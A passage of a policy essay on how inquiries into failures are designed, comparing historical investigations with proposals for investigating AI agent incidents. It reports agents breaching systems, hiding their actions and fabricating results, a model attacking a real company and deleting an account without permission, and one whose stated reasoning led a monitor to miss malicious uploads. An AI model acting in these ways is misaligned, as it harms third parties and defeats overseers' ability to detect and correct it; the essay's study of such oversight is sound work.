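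The best argument for Baird's commission may be that somebody needs to work out the details of the other designs. A panel that both parties respect could help Congress settle a standing board's triggers, powers and budget.

### Outside experts at a company's invitation

METR made its own proposal in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May report, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In some, agents had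 fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

METR says an investigation should first establish what the agents did, using questions much like those its team later answered about OpenAI. It should also ask which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then carry out a root-cause analysis, tracing the failure past its immediate trigger to the conditions that produced it. For an AI agent, this means asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need deep access, including the ability to run the models and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

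The August investigation of OpenAI was narrower and left out the questions about training and fixes. Redwood Research says nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said its agents were using unapproved message boards during training as early as May. As a result, the researchers could describe that week in detail but could say very little about how the agents came to behave that way.

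Experts invited by a company can start within days, without waiting for a law, and may already know its models. A new public board would struggle to match METR's skills at first. But the company can decline to invite anybody, or can leave out the questions it least wants to answer. Outsiders can use METR's standard to notice such omissions but not to prevent them.

The response to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City oil refinery in March 2005 suggests one solution. During its investigation, the US Chemical Safety Board, a standing body for industrial chemical accidents, publicly urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's American refineries. BP agreed, paid for the panel and chose the former secretary of state James Baker to lead it. The panel published a critical report in January 2007, and the board published its own findings on the explosion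 two months later. BP's panel didn't have to explain the explosion because a public body with the power to compel evidence was already doing so. METR's investigation had no such body working alongside it.

### Reports to a regulator that can investigate

An investigator can't examine a failure that only the company knows about. A company that discovers a failure may also wait to tell the victim. Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August 2026 but did not tell the Australian government until September. Laws that require companies to report incidents would make such delays less common, which is the main attraction of an inquiry design that starts with incident reports.

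The table compares the main laws and bills. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

| Law or bill | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
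| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents | State government, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Duties in force since August 2025 and Commission enforcement powers since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
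| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | US Secretary of Commerce, within 7 days of discovery | Bill in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights; deception of the developer; loss of control; catastrophic harm | US Department of Commerce, within 72 hours | Bill in the House since 23 July 2026 |

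The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* adds that the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* records the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, which would also replace the reporting rules in the state laws. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill, and both will lapse if not passed before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

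The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, they thought it was unclear whether the breach met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

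METR's investigation later found that the agents had tried to hide the breach. This strengthens the argument that it was reportable, but doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. The finding also supports the article's main criticism, that a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure, including in unreleased models.

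Broader reporting triggers might have helped most before the Hugging Face attack, which began on 9 July according to The Decoder. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that an internal system had been taken over. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the takeover counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government by about 8 July.

A report alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Commerce could add requirements later, but the bill gives it no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents. Commerce could suspend a model only if the secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe. An official with investigative powers could at least have asked OpenAI on 8 July why it had resumed cybersecurity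 tests the day before. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve forensic records as well as report incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

Of the systems in the table, only the EU's now combines reports with a regulator that can demand information and examine the model itself. Under the code of practice, a developer must send its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU system would in principle give a regulator far more information than the state laws do, but companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and the AI Act's disputed research exemption could exclude tests like OpenAI's.

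Nuclear power offers a more established precedent. American plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of serious events within hours, and the commission can send a team to investigate. However, the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the failure it is investigating. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s for this reason, and the FAA probably would not have criticised its own oversight of Boeing as plainly as the NTSB did.

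Companies may also tell a regulator less if it can fine them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a badly written rule could even discourage companies from looking for problems. For example, if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports and, in an emergency, send a brief notice first and the details later.

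### Where the designs differ

These designs could work together. A standing board could use mandatory reports to decide which incidents deserve its attention, and it could hire researchers from METR. But the designs differ on five points: who appoints the investigators and sets their scope, what evidence they can see, whether they assign blame, whether they can examine an organisation's culture, and who makes sure something changes afterwards.

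| | Standing board | One-off commission | Invited experts | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and scope | Law sets the triggers; a permanent body picks cases within them | Congress or the president decides each time | The company decides, or negotiates | The regulator decides, within its legal remit |
| Evidence | Power to compel | Depends on the law or order that creates it | Whatever the company agrees to show | Power to compel, if the law grants it |
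| Blame | No legal fault, on the NTSB model | Depends on its terms of reference | Usually none | Can lead to fines |
| Culture | Can examine management | Can examine a company or the whole industry | Only with the company's consent | Mainly checks whether companies follow the rules |
| Follow-up | Permanent staff can track recommendations | Usually disbands after reporting | The company chooses what to adopt | Can order changes, if the law allows |

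## Who appoints the inquiry and sets its scope

Almost everybody who calls for an inquiry wants it to be independent. They expect outsiders to find out more, because outsiders have no mistakes of their own to hide, and governments to find the results harder to ignore. Independence depends on at least four things: who appoints the members, who pays, who decides the scope, and who controls what the public can read. An inquiry can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, Lord Franks's committee on the Falklands had members from both main parties, but Thatcher could still delete passages from its report.

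### One bombing, four investigations

Most failures get only one serious investigation, so it is hard to tell what difference independence makes. The Manchester Arena bombing is probably the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because four sets of investigators examined what MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had done before the attack. On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a bomb as they left a concert. MI5 had briefly investigated him in 2014 and closed the case. In the months before the attack it received two pieces of intelligence about him, which are still secret, and did not reopen the case.

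| Investigation | Who appointed the investigators | Evidence | Conclusion about MI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviews, 2017 | MI5 and the police | Their own files and staff | Officers thought the intelligence concerned ordinary crime or something innocent; MI5 would probably not have stopped the plot anyway |
| David Anderson, December 2017 | Home secretary | The internal reviews and secret material behind them | The reviews were sound, though MI5 might conceivably have averted the attack "had the cards fallen differently" |
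| Intelligence and Security Committee, November 2018 | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Written and oral evidence from the agencies | MI5 made several mistakes and missed potential opportunities to prevent the attack |
| Public inquiry under Sir John Saunders, March 2023 | Home secretary | Power to compel; officers testified in closed hearings | MI5 missed a significant opportunity, and its account of what officers had thought was inaccurate |

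Saunders, a retired High Court judge, questioned the officers who had handled the intelligence. One of them had thought at the time that the second piece might point to a pressing threat to national security, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day. Saunders concluded that MI5 missed a chance to investigate further because of this delay. When Abedi returned from Libya, four days before the attack, officers might, for instance, have followed him to the car where he kept his explosives. Saunders could not say whether they would have stopped him, but he thought there was a realistic possibility. He also thought that parts of MI5's official account justified its actions in retrospect instead of describing what its officers had believed at the time.

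A home secretary appointed both Anderson and Saunders, and public money paid for the work of both, so the method of appointment can't explain why Saunders learned more. Their tasks and powers are a more likely explanation. Anderson, a barrister who used to review Britain's terrorism laws for the government, had to check the agencies' reviews rather than start again. He had about five months and no power to compel evidence. Saunders had his own legal team and could put officers under oath, and lawyers for the victims' families questioned an MI5 witness in the open hearings.

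Saunders also had much more time. He reported almost six years after the attack, and the 2020 trial of Abedi's brother had revealed more about the plot. But his most important new evidence was what an officer remembered thinking in 2017. Investigators could have asked the officer about it that summer, when the memory was fresher.

The parliamentary committee provides the best evidence that independence matters in its own right. Its members judged MI5 more harshly than Anderson did on broadly similar evidence, but they did not discover that MI5's account of its officers' thinking was wrong. So independence may have affected how severely investigators judged the facts, while the power to question individual officers gave them better facts. This is only one case, and each set of investigators could read earlier investigators' work, so it can't settle the matter.

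The more independent investigations did not clearly produce more reform. The internal reviews made over a hundred recommendations, including changes to how MI5 uses data and rechecks closed cases, and Anderson reported in 2019 that the agencies had made good progress on them. MI5 had already changed many of its procedures by the time Saunders published his findings on it. In 2025 Parliament did pass a law on security at public venues, which Saunders had recommended in an earlier volume. But Figen Murray, whose son died in the bombing, had begun campaigning for it before Saunders's hearings opened.

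Two inquiries into Bloody Sunday also suggest that an eminent chairman isn't enough. In January 1972 British soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march in Northern Ireland. Lord Widgery, England's most senior judge, concluded within three months that the soldiers had fired after coming under attack. In 2010, after a 12-year inquiry, another senior judge, Lord Saville, overturned this and found that none of the dead or injured had posed a threat of death or serious injury. Thomas and colleagues criticise even this inquiry for its narrow focus on the events of that day, which made the killings look like a local failure and left the army's wider conduct in Northern Ireland largely unexamined.

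### What the terms of reference leave out

The Robb-Silberman commission wrote in its 2005 report on Iraq that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments". It interviewed policymakers, but only about how the agencies had reached their judgments and passed them on. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. That finding was within its scope, but a casual reader could easily take it to mean that the White House had presented the intelligence fairly, a question the commission couldn't examine.

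The Senate Intelligence Committee took up that question and reported in June 2008, more than five years after the invasion. It found that Bush and his officials had gone beyond the intelligence when they suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. The committee approved the report by ten votes to five, with most of its Republicans opposed. The limit on Robb–Silberman probably helped its members agree, since they didn't have to judge the president who had appointed them. But it also meant that the public got the rest of the story three years later, from a divided committee.

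Britain's Butler Review lost the support of both main opposition parties because of its scope. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because the review would not examine the government's decision to go to war. The Conservatives agreed at first but withdrew in March 2004, after Butler decided to concentrate on systems and procedures rather than on what individuals had done. Michael Mates, the Conservative MP on the committee, stayed on in a personal capacity.

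Butler still criticised the informal way Tony Blair's government took decisions, so a determined chairman can reach further than the terms of reference seem to allow. But he didn't judge the decision to go to war. Sir John Chilcot, a member of Butler's committee, later led the Iraq Inquiry, whose terms did cover that decision. He concluded that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. The wider scope surely helped, although Chilcot also had seven years and far more documents.

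The Franks Committee had a broad scope, which included the policies of earlier governments. Its critics objected to the conclusion it drew from the evidence. The committee found that the intelligence assessment staff had not updated their main assessment of the Argentine threat since July 1981, and that announcing the withdrawal of the patrol ship HMS *Endurance* had been a mistake. But its last paragraph said it would not be justified in blaming the government for the Argentine junta's decision to invade. James Callaghan, a former Labour prime minister, told Parliament that Franks had painted a good picture for 338 paragraphs and then thrown a "bucket of whitewash" over it.

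Callaghan was hardly neutral, since people had contrasted Thatcher's handling of the islands with his decision to send ships there in 1977. But he had a point. People wanted to know whether her government should have done more to deter the junta's decision to invade. The final paragraph addressed the easier question of whether Thatcher was to blame for that decision, and few people thought she was.

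In a more recent dispute, Rogers (2026) argues in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* that New Zealand's Royal Commission on the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks narrowed its scope from what the intelligence agencies should have known about the attacker to what they actually held. Under the narrower scope, the agencies could not be at fault if they held nothing damning. The commissioners, who could compel testimony, thought the attacker's social media posts just before the attack had little relevance. Two researchers without special powers have since used his posts to trace how he became radicalised. According to Rogers, the commissioners also sealed their evidence permanently, so other researchers can't check their conclusions.

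Rogers goes too far in saying that this left nothing to learn. The commission also had to consider whether the agencies could have done anything else to prevent the attack, and it criticised them for concentrating too heavily on Islamist terrorism. His complaint about the sealed evidence is stronger. Some of the material must have been sensitive, but permanently sealing all of it protects the agencies' secrets and also shields the commissioners from correction.

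### Conflicts of interest on the 9/11 Commission

President Bush first chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, to chair the 9/11 Commission. Kissinger ran a consulting firm whose client list was confidential, and victims' relatives asked whether any of the clients were Saudi. He resigned less than three weeks after his appointment, when it became clear that he would have to disclose the list. The Democrats' choice for vice chairman, George Mitchell, had resigned two days earlier, partly because he did not want to cut ties with his law firm. Two less famous politicians, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, replaced them and led the commission to a unanimous report, so the disclosure rule seems to have done no harm.

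The argument over Philip Zelikow, the executive director, lasted much longer. He had written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, and had worked on the transition from the Clinton administration to the Bush administration, when officials were deciding how much attention to give al-Qaeda. He had also drafted much of the Bush administration's 2002 national security strategy. A group of victims' relatives demanded his resignation. Kean and Hamilton kept him, but he stayed out of the investigation of the transition, and the commission's staff interviewed him as a witness.

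In a 2008 history of the commission, the journalist Philip Shenon reported that Zelikow had stayed in contact with the White House and that some of the staff suspected him of protecting Rice. Zelikow denied it. Still, the commission pressed the White House into releasing the president's briefing of 6 August 2001, headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which embarrassed Bush and Rice. But the report was gentle about the decisions of senior officials in both administrations, which may reflect Zelikow's influence or only the compromises needed for a unanimous report.

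The government could also influence the commission through its funding. Congress initially gave the commission $3 million, which was far too little, and the commissioners had to ask for more while investigating the administration whose support they needed. They eventually got about $15 million. Nobody has shown that this changed a finding, but a government can more easily put pressure on an inquiry that has to ask for more money partway through than on one that is fully funded from the start.

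### Israel's inquiry into October 7

More than three years after Hamas killed over 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the country has no official commission of inquiry, largely because its politicians can't agree on who should appoint one. By law, the president of the Supreme Court would choose the members of a state commission. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time of the attack, had spent much of that year trying to reduce the court's power.

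Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, traces how Netanyahu's position changed. In October 2023 he promised that everyone would have to give answers, "including me", but only after the war. In January 2024 he added that commanders shouldn't have to consult lawyers while directing a battle. Dana Blander writes in The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* that the government later raised a different objection, that the public would not trust a commission whose members the Supreme Court president had picked. By October 2026 Netanyahu was the only senior leader from the day of the attack who had not endorsed a state commission. The men who had led the army, military intelligence, the Shin Bet security service and the defence ministry all supported one.

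Netanyahu's coalition proposed a panel of six instead, with three members chosen by each side of parliament, and its bill passed a first vote in July 2026. The opposition refused to cooperate. But under the bill the panel could work with only three members (Ettinger, 2026, *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed*), so Netanyahu's allies could have ended up appointing all of them. This seems worse than political appointment in itself. Politicians also appointed the 9/11 Commission, but it could issue a subpoena only if its chairman and vice chairman agreed or six of its ten members voted for it, so neither party could run it alone.

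The complaint about the court has some substance. Some bereaved families distrust its president, Yitzhak Amit. President Isaac Herzog suggested a compromise in which Amit's deputy, Noam Sohlberg, whom the right finds more acceptable, would help choose the members.

The State Comptroller, the government's auditor, also investigated the attack, but in June 2026 the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority in some of those investigations, so several audits had to be halted (The Jerusalem Post, *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*). In July the government told the court that it had not had time to pass its inquiry law and that judges should not rule during an election campaign (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it ‘didn’t have time’*). In September the judges postponed their decision until after the election and gave the government until 15 January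 2027 to report back, according to the news site ynet.

The election on 27 October gave neither side a clear majority, but Netanyahu's opponents, led by the former general Gadi Eisenkot, took control of parliament's agenda. On 25 November, parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for a five-member state commission with a budget of seven million shekels and a year to produce an interim report. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) notes that the bill must pass three more votes to become law.

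The two sides also disagree about scope. Netanyahu's party, Likud, wants the investigation to go back to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, while Eisenkot's bill starts with the 2014 war, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026). Each date suits the side that proposed it. Netanyahu was prime minister for all but about a year and a half between the 2014 war and the October 7 attack, and starting in 2005 would spread responsibility over more governments. The bill would also have the commission examine suspected foreign influence in Netanyahu's office, which makes it easier for Likud to argue that he is the inquiry's real target. This kind of argument has a precedent in the Agranat Commission, whose limited mandate left generals more exposed than ministers.

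Netanyahu recently changed his position again. On 20 November, Israel National News' *Netanyahu demands no state October 7 inquiry as condition for unity government* (2026) reported that he wanted to ban any state inquiry during the term of a joint government with Eisenkot. On 4 December, he said for the first time that he would accept a state inquiry if both sides agreed on the judge who would lead it. Eisenkot's party replied that Netanyahu's negotiators had been taking a different position in private, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026). At that point the parties had not formed a government, and the bill had not passed.

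Critics of the government told Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, that the delay makes it more likely that evidence will be lost and testimony confused. Nobody can yet say how much evidence has been lost, but some harm is already visible. Israelis voted without an official account of the attack, though two-thirds of Israeli Jews had told pollsters that it was central to their choice of party. Netanyahu's former military secretary, Avi Gil, gave his version on television and said he would have preferred to give it to a state commission. Blander argues that conspiracy theories have spread in the meantime. Milshtein (2026), in *The battle over Oct. 7*, warns that political divisions may now stop even a state commission from establishing the truth.

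Israel's law tries to prevent fights over appointments by settling in advance who chooses the members. This doesn't work if the government can refuse to start the inquiry. A standing board could start one without the government's permission.

### The case for using insiders

Insiders have advantages. They know which records exist, they can understand them quickly, and their colleagues may take criticism from them more seriously. Tama's finding that commissions have more influence when the executive branch sets them up and MI5's progress on its own recommendations are both consistent with this. Zelikow's years in government also helped him work out what to ask for and which reforms the White House might accept.

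But the Manchester case shows that people can know an organisation very well and still give a misleading account of it. MI5's reviewers had better access to its staff than any outsider, yet the agency's account of those staff's thinking was wrong in an important respect. The reforms may still have been worthwhile, since MI5 could see that it should recheck closed cases without knowing exactly what one officer had thought. An internal review may be good enough for prompt practical fixes, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether the organisation was at fault.

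A body that starts out close to the organisation it is investigating can also become more independent. NASA appointed the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* on the day of the accident in 2003. The board began work within hours, which a commission appointed by Congress could not have done, but members of Congress doubted that it would be free to criticise the agency. Its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, got NASA to rewrite the board's charter and brought in members from outside government. By the time the board wrote its conclusions, it controlled them, and it severely criticised NASA's management.

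### Choosing investigators for AI

Independence is especially hard to secure in AI inquiries because so few people can do the work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and later provided much of Redwood Research's funding. It also employed Ajeya Cotra before she joined METR. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. These ties could make an investigator too gentle with a former employer or too hard on a competitor of a company that a donor has invested in.

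None of this shows that the investigation of OpenAI's agents was biased, and the researchers did contradict OpenAI about the agents' motives. But another team with the same ties might be less careful, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Excluding everyone with such ties would probably leave an inquiry without people who could interpret the transcripts. A more practical rule would require investigators to disclose their funders, former employers and shareholdings, as the 9/11 Commission's members had to, and would keep them out of decisions in which they have a direct interest. People with close ties to a company could still explain the evidence, as Boeing's engineers do for the NTSB, while others write the conclusions.

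The older cases suggest that reformers should worry at least as much about scope as about who appoints the investigators. OpenAI controlled METR's scope, which kept management's decisions out of the investigation, and a different team with the same seven questions would have missed them too. A regulator or standing board could write the questions and give investigators the right to follow the evidence beyond them. A company that still invites its own investigators could at least let them publish any question it refuses to include. All the large AI companies could pay into a shared fund for the work, so that no investigator depended on the company under investigation.

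Researchers have a better chance of learning whether the choice of who appoints an inquiry affects its findings for AI than for intelligence, because AI incidents are more common than surprise attacks. A regulator could pick a few dozen incidents at random and have two teams investigate each one, one chosen by the company and the other by the regulator. Both teams would get the same data and questions, and neither would see the other's draft. The regulator could then compare their findings, and later check which explanations held up and which recommendations the companies adopted. If the teams usually agreed, independent appointment would matter mainly for public trust. If the regulator's teams kept finding management failures that the companies' teams had missed, there would be a strong case for no longer letting companies choose the investigators.

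## Access to documents, logs and models

Independent investigators can correct an organisation's account of a failure only if they see the records behind it. In May 2003, witnesses from NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, told the 9/11 Commission that they had known about the hijacking of United Airlines flight 93 for 47 minutes before it crashed in Pennsylvania, and about the hijacking of American Airlines flight 77 for 14 minutes before it hit the Pentagon. The commission's staff later found that the military had not been told of either hijacking before the plane crashed.

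### Subpoenas for the 9/11 records

The staff had trouble getting the tapes, logs and emails they needed to work this out. In May 2003 the commission asked the FAA for all material on how it had tracked the hijacked planes and communicated with NORAD. *FAA History October 15, 2003* (Brown, 2013) quotes the agency's chronology of what followed. The FAA delivered 40 boxes containing 150,000 pages in September, but the commission then learned from interviews that some material was missing. It issued a subpoena in October, and the FAA partly blamed its search procedures for the gaps.

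The 9/11 Commission next sought records from NORAD. In their *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) of 7 November, the commissioners complained that officials had several times mistakenly assured them that the commission had received every record. Government Executive's *Sept. 11 commission to subpoena Pentagon for critical documents* (2003) adds that the commission was also threatening to subpoena the White House and the CIA.

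The NORAD tapes showed that fighters had taken off from Langley air base in Virginia that morning to chase American Airlines flight 11, which was mistakenly reported to be heading for Washington after it had already hit the World Trade Center. Officials had said or implied that the jets were responding to flight 77 or flight 93. If the commission had accepted the official times, it would probably have asked why the pilots responded so slowly to the warnings, when the problem was that the warnings had not reached them.

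The 9/11 Commission's staff asked two inspectors general to find out whether anybody had lied. Zinser (2006), in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly made false statements about when they notified the military. One executive had taken the time for flight 77 from a military log without checking the aircraft's tail number, which belonged to flight 11. Two other executives learned that a different statement to the commission was wrong but didn't correct it because they thought a colleague would. An organisation can therefore mislead an inquiry without meaning to, so investigators need the original logs as well as summaries of them.

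The disputes took up a lot of the commission's time. New York City had still not produced recordings of emergency calls and interviews with firefighters more than four months after the commission requested them, so the commission subpoenaed the city too. UPI (2003) reported that the missing NORAD records would cause "significant delays". The commission eventually asked for more time, partly because of these disputes, according to CBS News. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Grants Extension to 9/11 Commission* reported that Bush at first objected but then agreed to move the deadline from 27 May to 26 July 2004. An accurate account of the morning was worth the two extra months. The commission might have avoided some of the delay by issuing subpoenas sooner, since it had complained in its *First Interim Report* in July 2003 that the Defense Department's delays were getting longer.

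### The president's daily briefings

A subpoena was less likely to work against the White House. The commission wanted to read items from the President's Daily Brief, a secret intelligence summary for the president and a few senior officials, to learn what warnings Clinton and Bush had received about al-Qaeda. Bush said its writers had to feel confident that nobody would politicise the briefs or expose them unnecessarily, according to CBS News.

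In November 2003 the 9/11 Commission and the White House reached a compromise, and the Commission published its terms. Kean, Hamilton, Gorelick and Zelikow could read a core group of items that were plainly critical to the investigation. Only Gorelick and Zelikow could read all several hundred relevant items, and they needed the White House's agreement to add any to the core group. The reviewers had to keep their notes at the White House, which could do a limited review of their summary before the other commissioners saw it. Victims' relatives had already demanded Zelikow's resignation because of his ties to Rice.

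The relatives' organisation, the Family Steering Committee, also objected to the deal. In *Access to Presidential Daily Briefings* (2003), it called for all ten commissioners to have access. Kean and Hamilton replied in *9/11 Panel* (2003) that the alternative was no access at all. The White House would have fought a subpoena to avoid setting a precedent, and the court case could have lasted longer than the commission.

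The relatives had reason to worry, because the White House went on to withhold the reviewers' notes from the full commission, and the two sides did not settle the dispute until February 2004. But Kean and Hamilton were probably right about the options they had at the time, since the White House could win by waiting for the commission to close. A standing board for AI would be in a stronger position against a company because it would have time to go to court.

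### Chilcot's seven years

The Iraq Inquiry could read far more than it could publish. Chilcot's team saw over 150,000 government documents, including the notes Blair sent Bush before the war. In January 2011 Britain's most senior civil servant, Gus O'Donnell, refused to let the inquiry publish extracts from the notes because he thought a prime minister and a president had to be able to write to each other in confidence. Chilcot protested that the public needed the extracts to understand the inquiry's conclusions.

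The government and the inquiry did not agree in principle until May 2014, under O'Donnell's successor, Jeremy Heywood, that the inquiry could publish quotations from the notes, or summaries, as long as it did not reveal Bush's views. The inquiry published more than two dozen of the notes with its report in July 2016, including one from July 2002 in which Blair told Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Some passages in the notes were blacked out.

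The inquiry also had to warn people it intended to criticise and give them a chance to respond. British lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a critical government report in the 1970s. Chilcot's team was still waiting for the last responses in the summer of 2015, and some bereaved military families threatened to sue over the delay. Chilcot said the process served accuracy as well as fairness, because respondents had identified government documents that the inquiry had never received, some of which raised new issues. Even a cooperative government may not know which documents it holds. To limit delays, an inquiry could set a short deadline for responses and extend it only for people who identify new evidence.

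These problems overlapped with the work of writing 2.6 million words, so it is hard to say how much each one delayed the report. People also disagree about what the public gained from the wait. Jervis thought the report largely confirmed what scholars already believed about the run-up to the war. "There are no bombshells", he wrote, and he found this reassuring because it suggested that an open society could learn the truth without such a long investigation. He also admired the report's detail and thought there was probably little left to uncover.

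Jervis knew the subject unusually well, and he acknowledged that people in Britain had reacted differently. Some of what scholars knew by 2016 also came from the inquiry's own public hearings, which had ended five years earlier. If he was right about the final report, Chilcot could have published much of the story in an interim report soon after the hearings. An AI inquiry would have even more reason to publish an interim report, because companies replace their models so quickly.

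### Late disclosure in the Horizon inquiry

The British inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software had the power to compel evidence but still struggled to get it. From 1999 to 2015 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing. Bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls. In July 2023 the inquiry was about to hear from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence the Post Office had used in its prosecutions. Late the night before, the Post Office's lawyers said they had found nearly 5,000 more documents that might be relevant.

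Williams postponed the hearing, then postponed it again that autumn after the Post Office found hundreds of thousands of emails on an older system. Jenkins finally testified in June 2024, almost a year late. Part of the problem was how the Post Office had searched its files, including which search terms it used and how it handled duplicates and attachments. Williams responded by warning that future demands for documents would carry the threat of criminal penalties.

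In an earlier court case brought by branch managers, the Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. The managers' technical expert eventually got access to it and used it to help show that Horizon was unreliable. An AI company's contractors may hold similar records. Investigators could therefore first ask the company for a list of every system that holds relevant records, including contractors' systems, and then check the company's searches by sampling, as METR did with the agents' messages.

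### What AI investigators need to see

The records an inquiry needs depend on the possible causes of the failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide these causes into three kinds. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as unclear instructions or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent used its information, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding its task. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a human.

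One of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 illustrates all three. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a fictional company's chat application as a security exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which was a contextual factor. After failing to break into the intended target, the model found a real company with a nearly identical name. It assumed that this company was part of the exercise, which was a cognitive error, and downloaded user data and deleted an account. The model was willing to attack without checking whether it had permission, probably because of its training, which was a system factor.

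The table sets out the main types of evidence about such an incident.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and reasoning records | What the agent did, and the reasons it gave | They can be very long or incomplete, and the stated reasons may be misleading |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted, and how to reproduce its behaviour | The company may have retired or locked the model |
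| Training data and reward settings | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | They are closely guarded, and testing a suspected cause can mean retraining a model |
| Monitoring alerts | What the company could have known, and when | Investigators also need the alerts that proved harmless |
| Staff messages | Who knew about the problem, and who decided to continue | They contain private and legally protected material |
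| Interviews | What people understood at the time, and where to find other records | Memories fade, and staff may fear for their jobs |

Transcripts can have gaps even when a company hands over everything it has. The transcripts METR received from OpenAI did not record when each action took place, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many also lacked small parts of an agent's activity, often because its software environment had reset.

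An agent's written reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems later reviewed the transcript and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its instructions, actions and results. The reasoning could mislead human investigators too, so it may help to have one of them read the actions first.

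METR's proposed standard covers much of what the table lists. According to The Decoder, investigators could run the models, search their training data, get complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would be the most direct test of a cause in training, but could be very expensive for a large model. Even with full access to its own training records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

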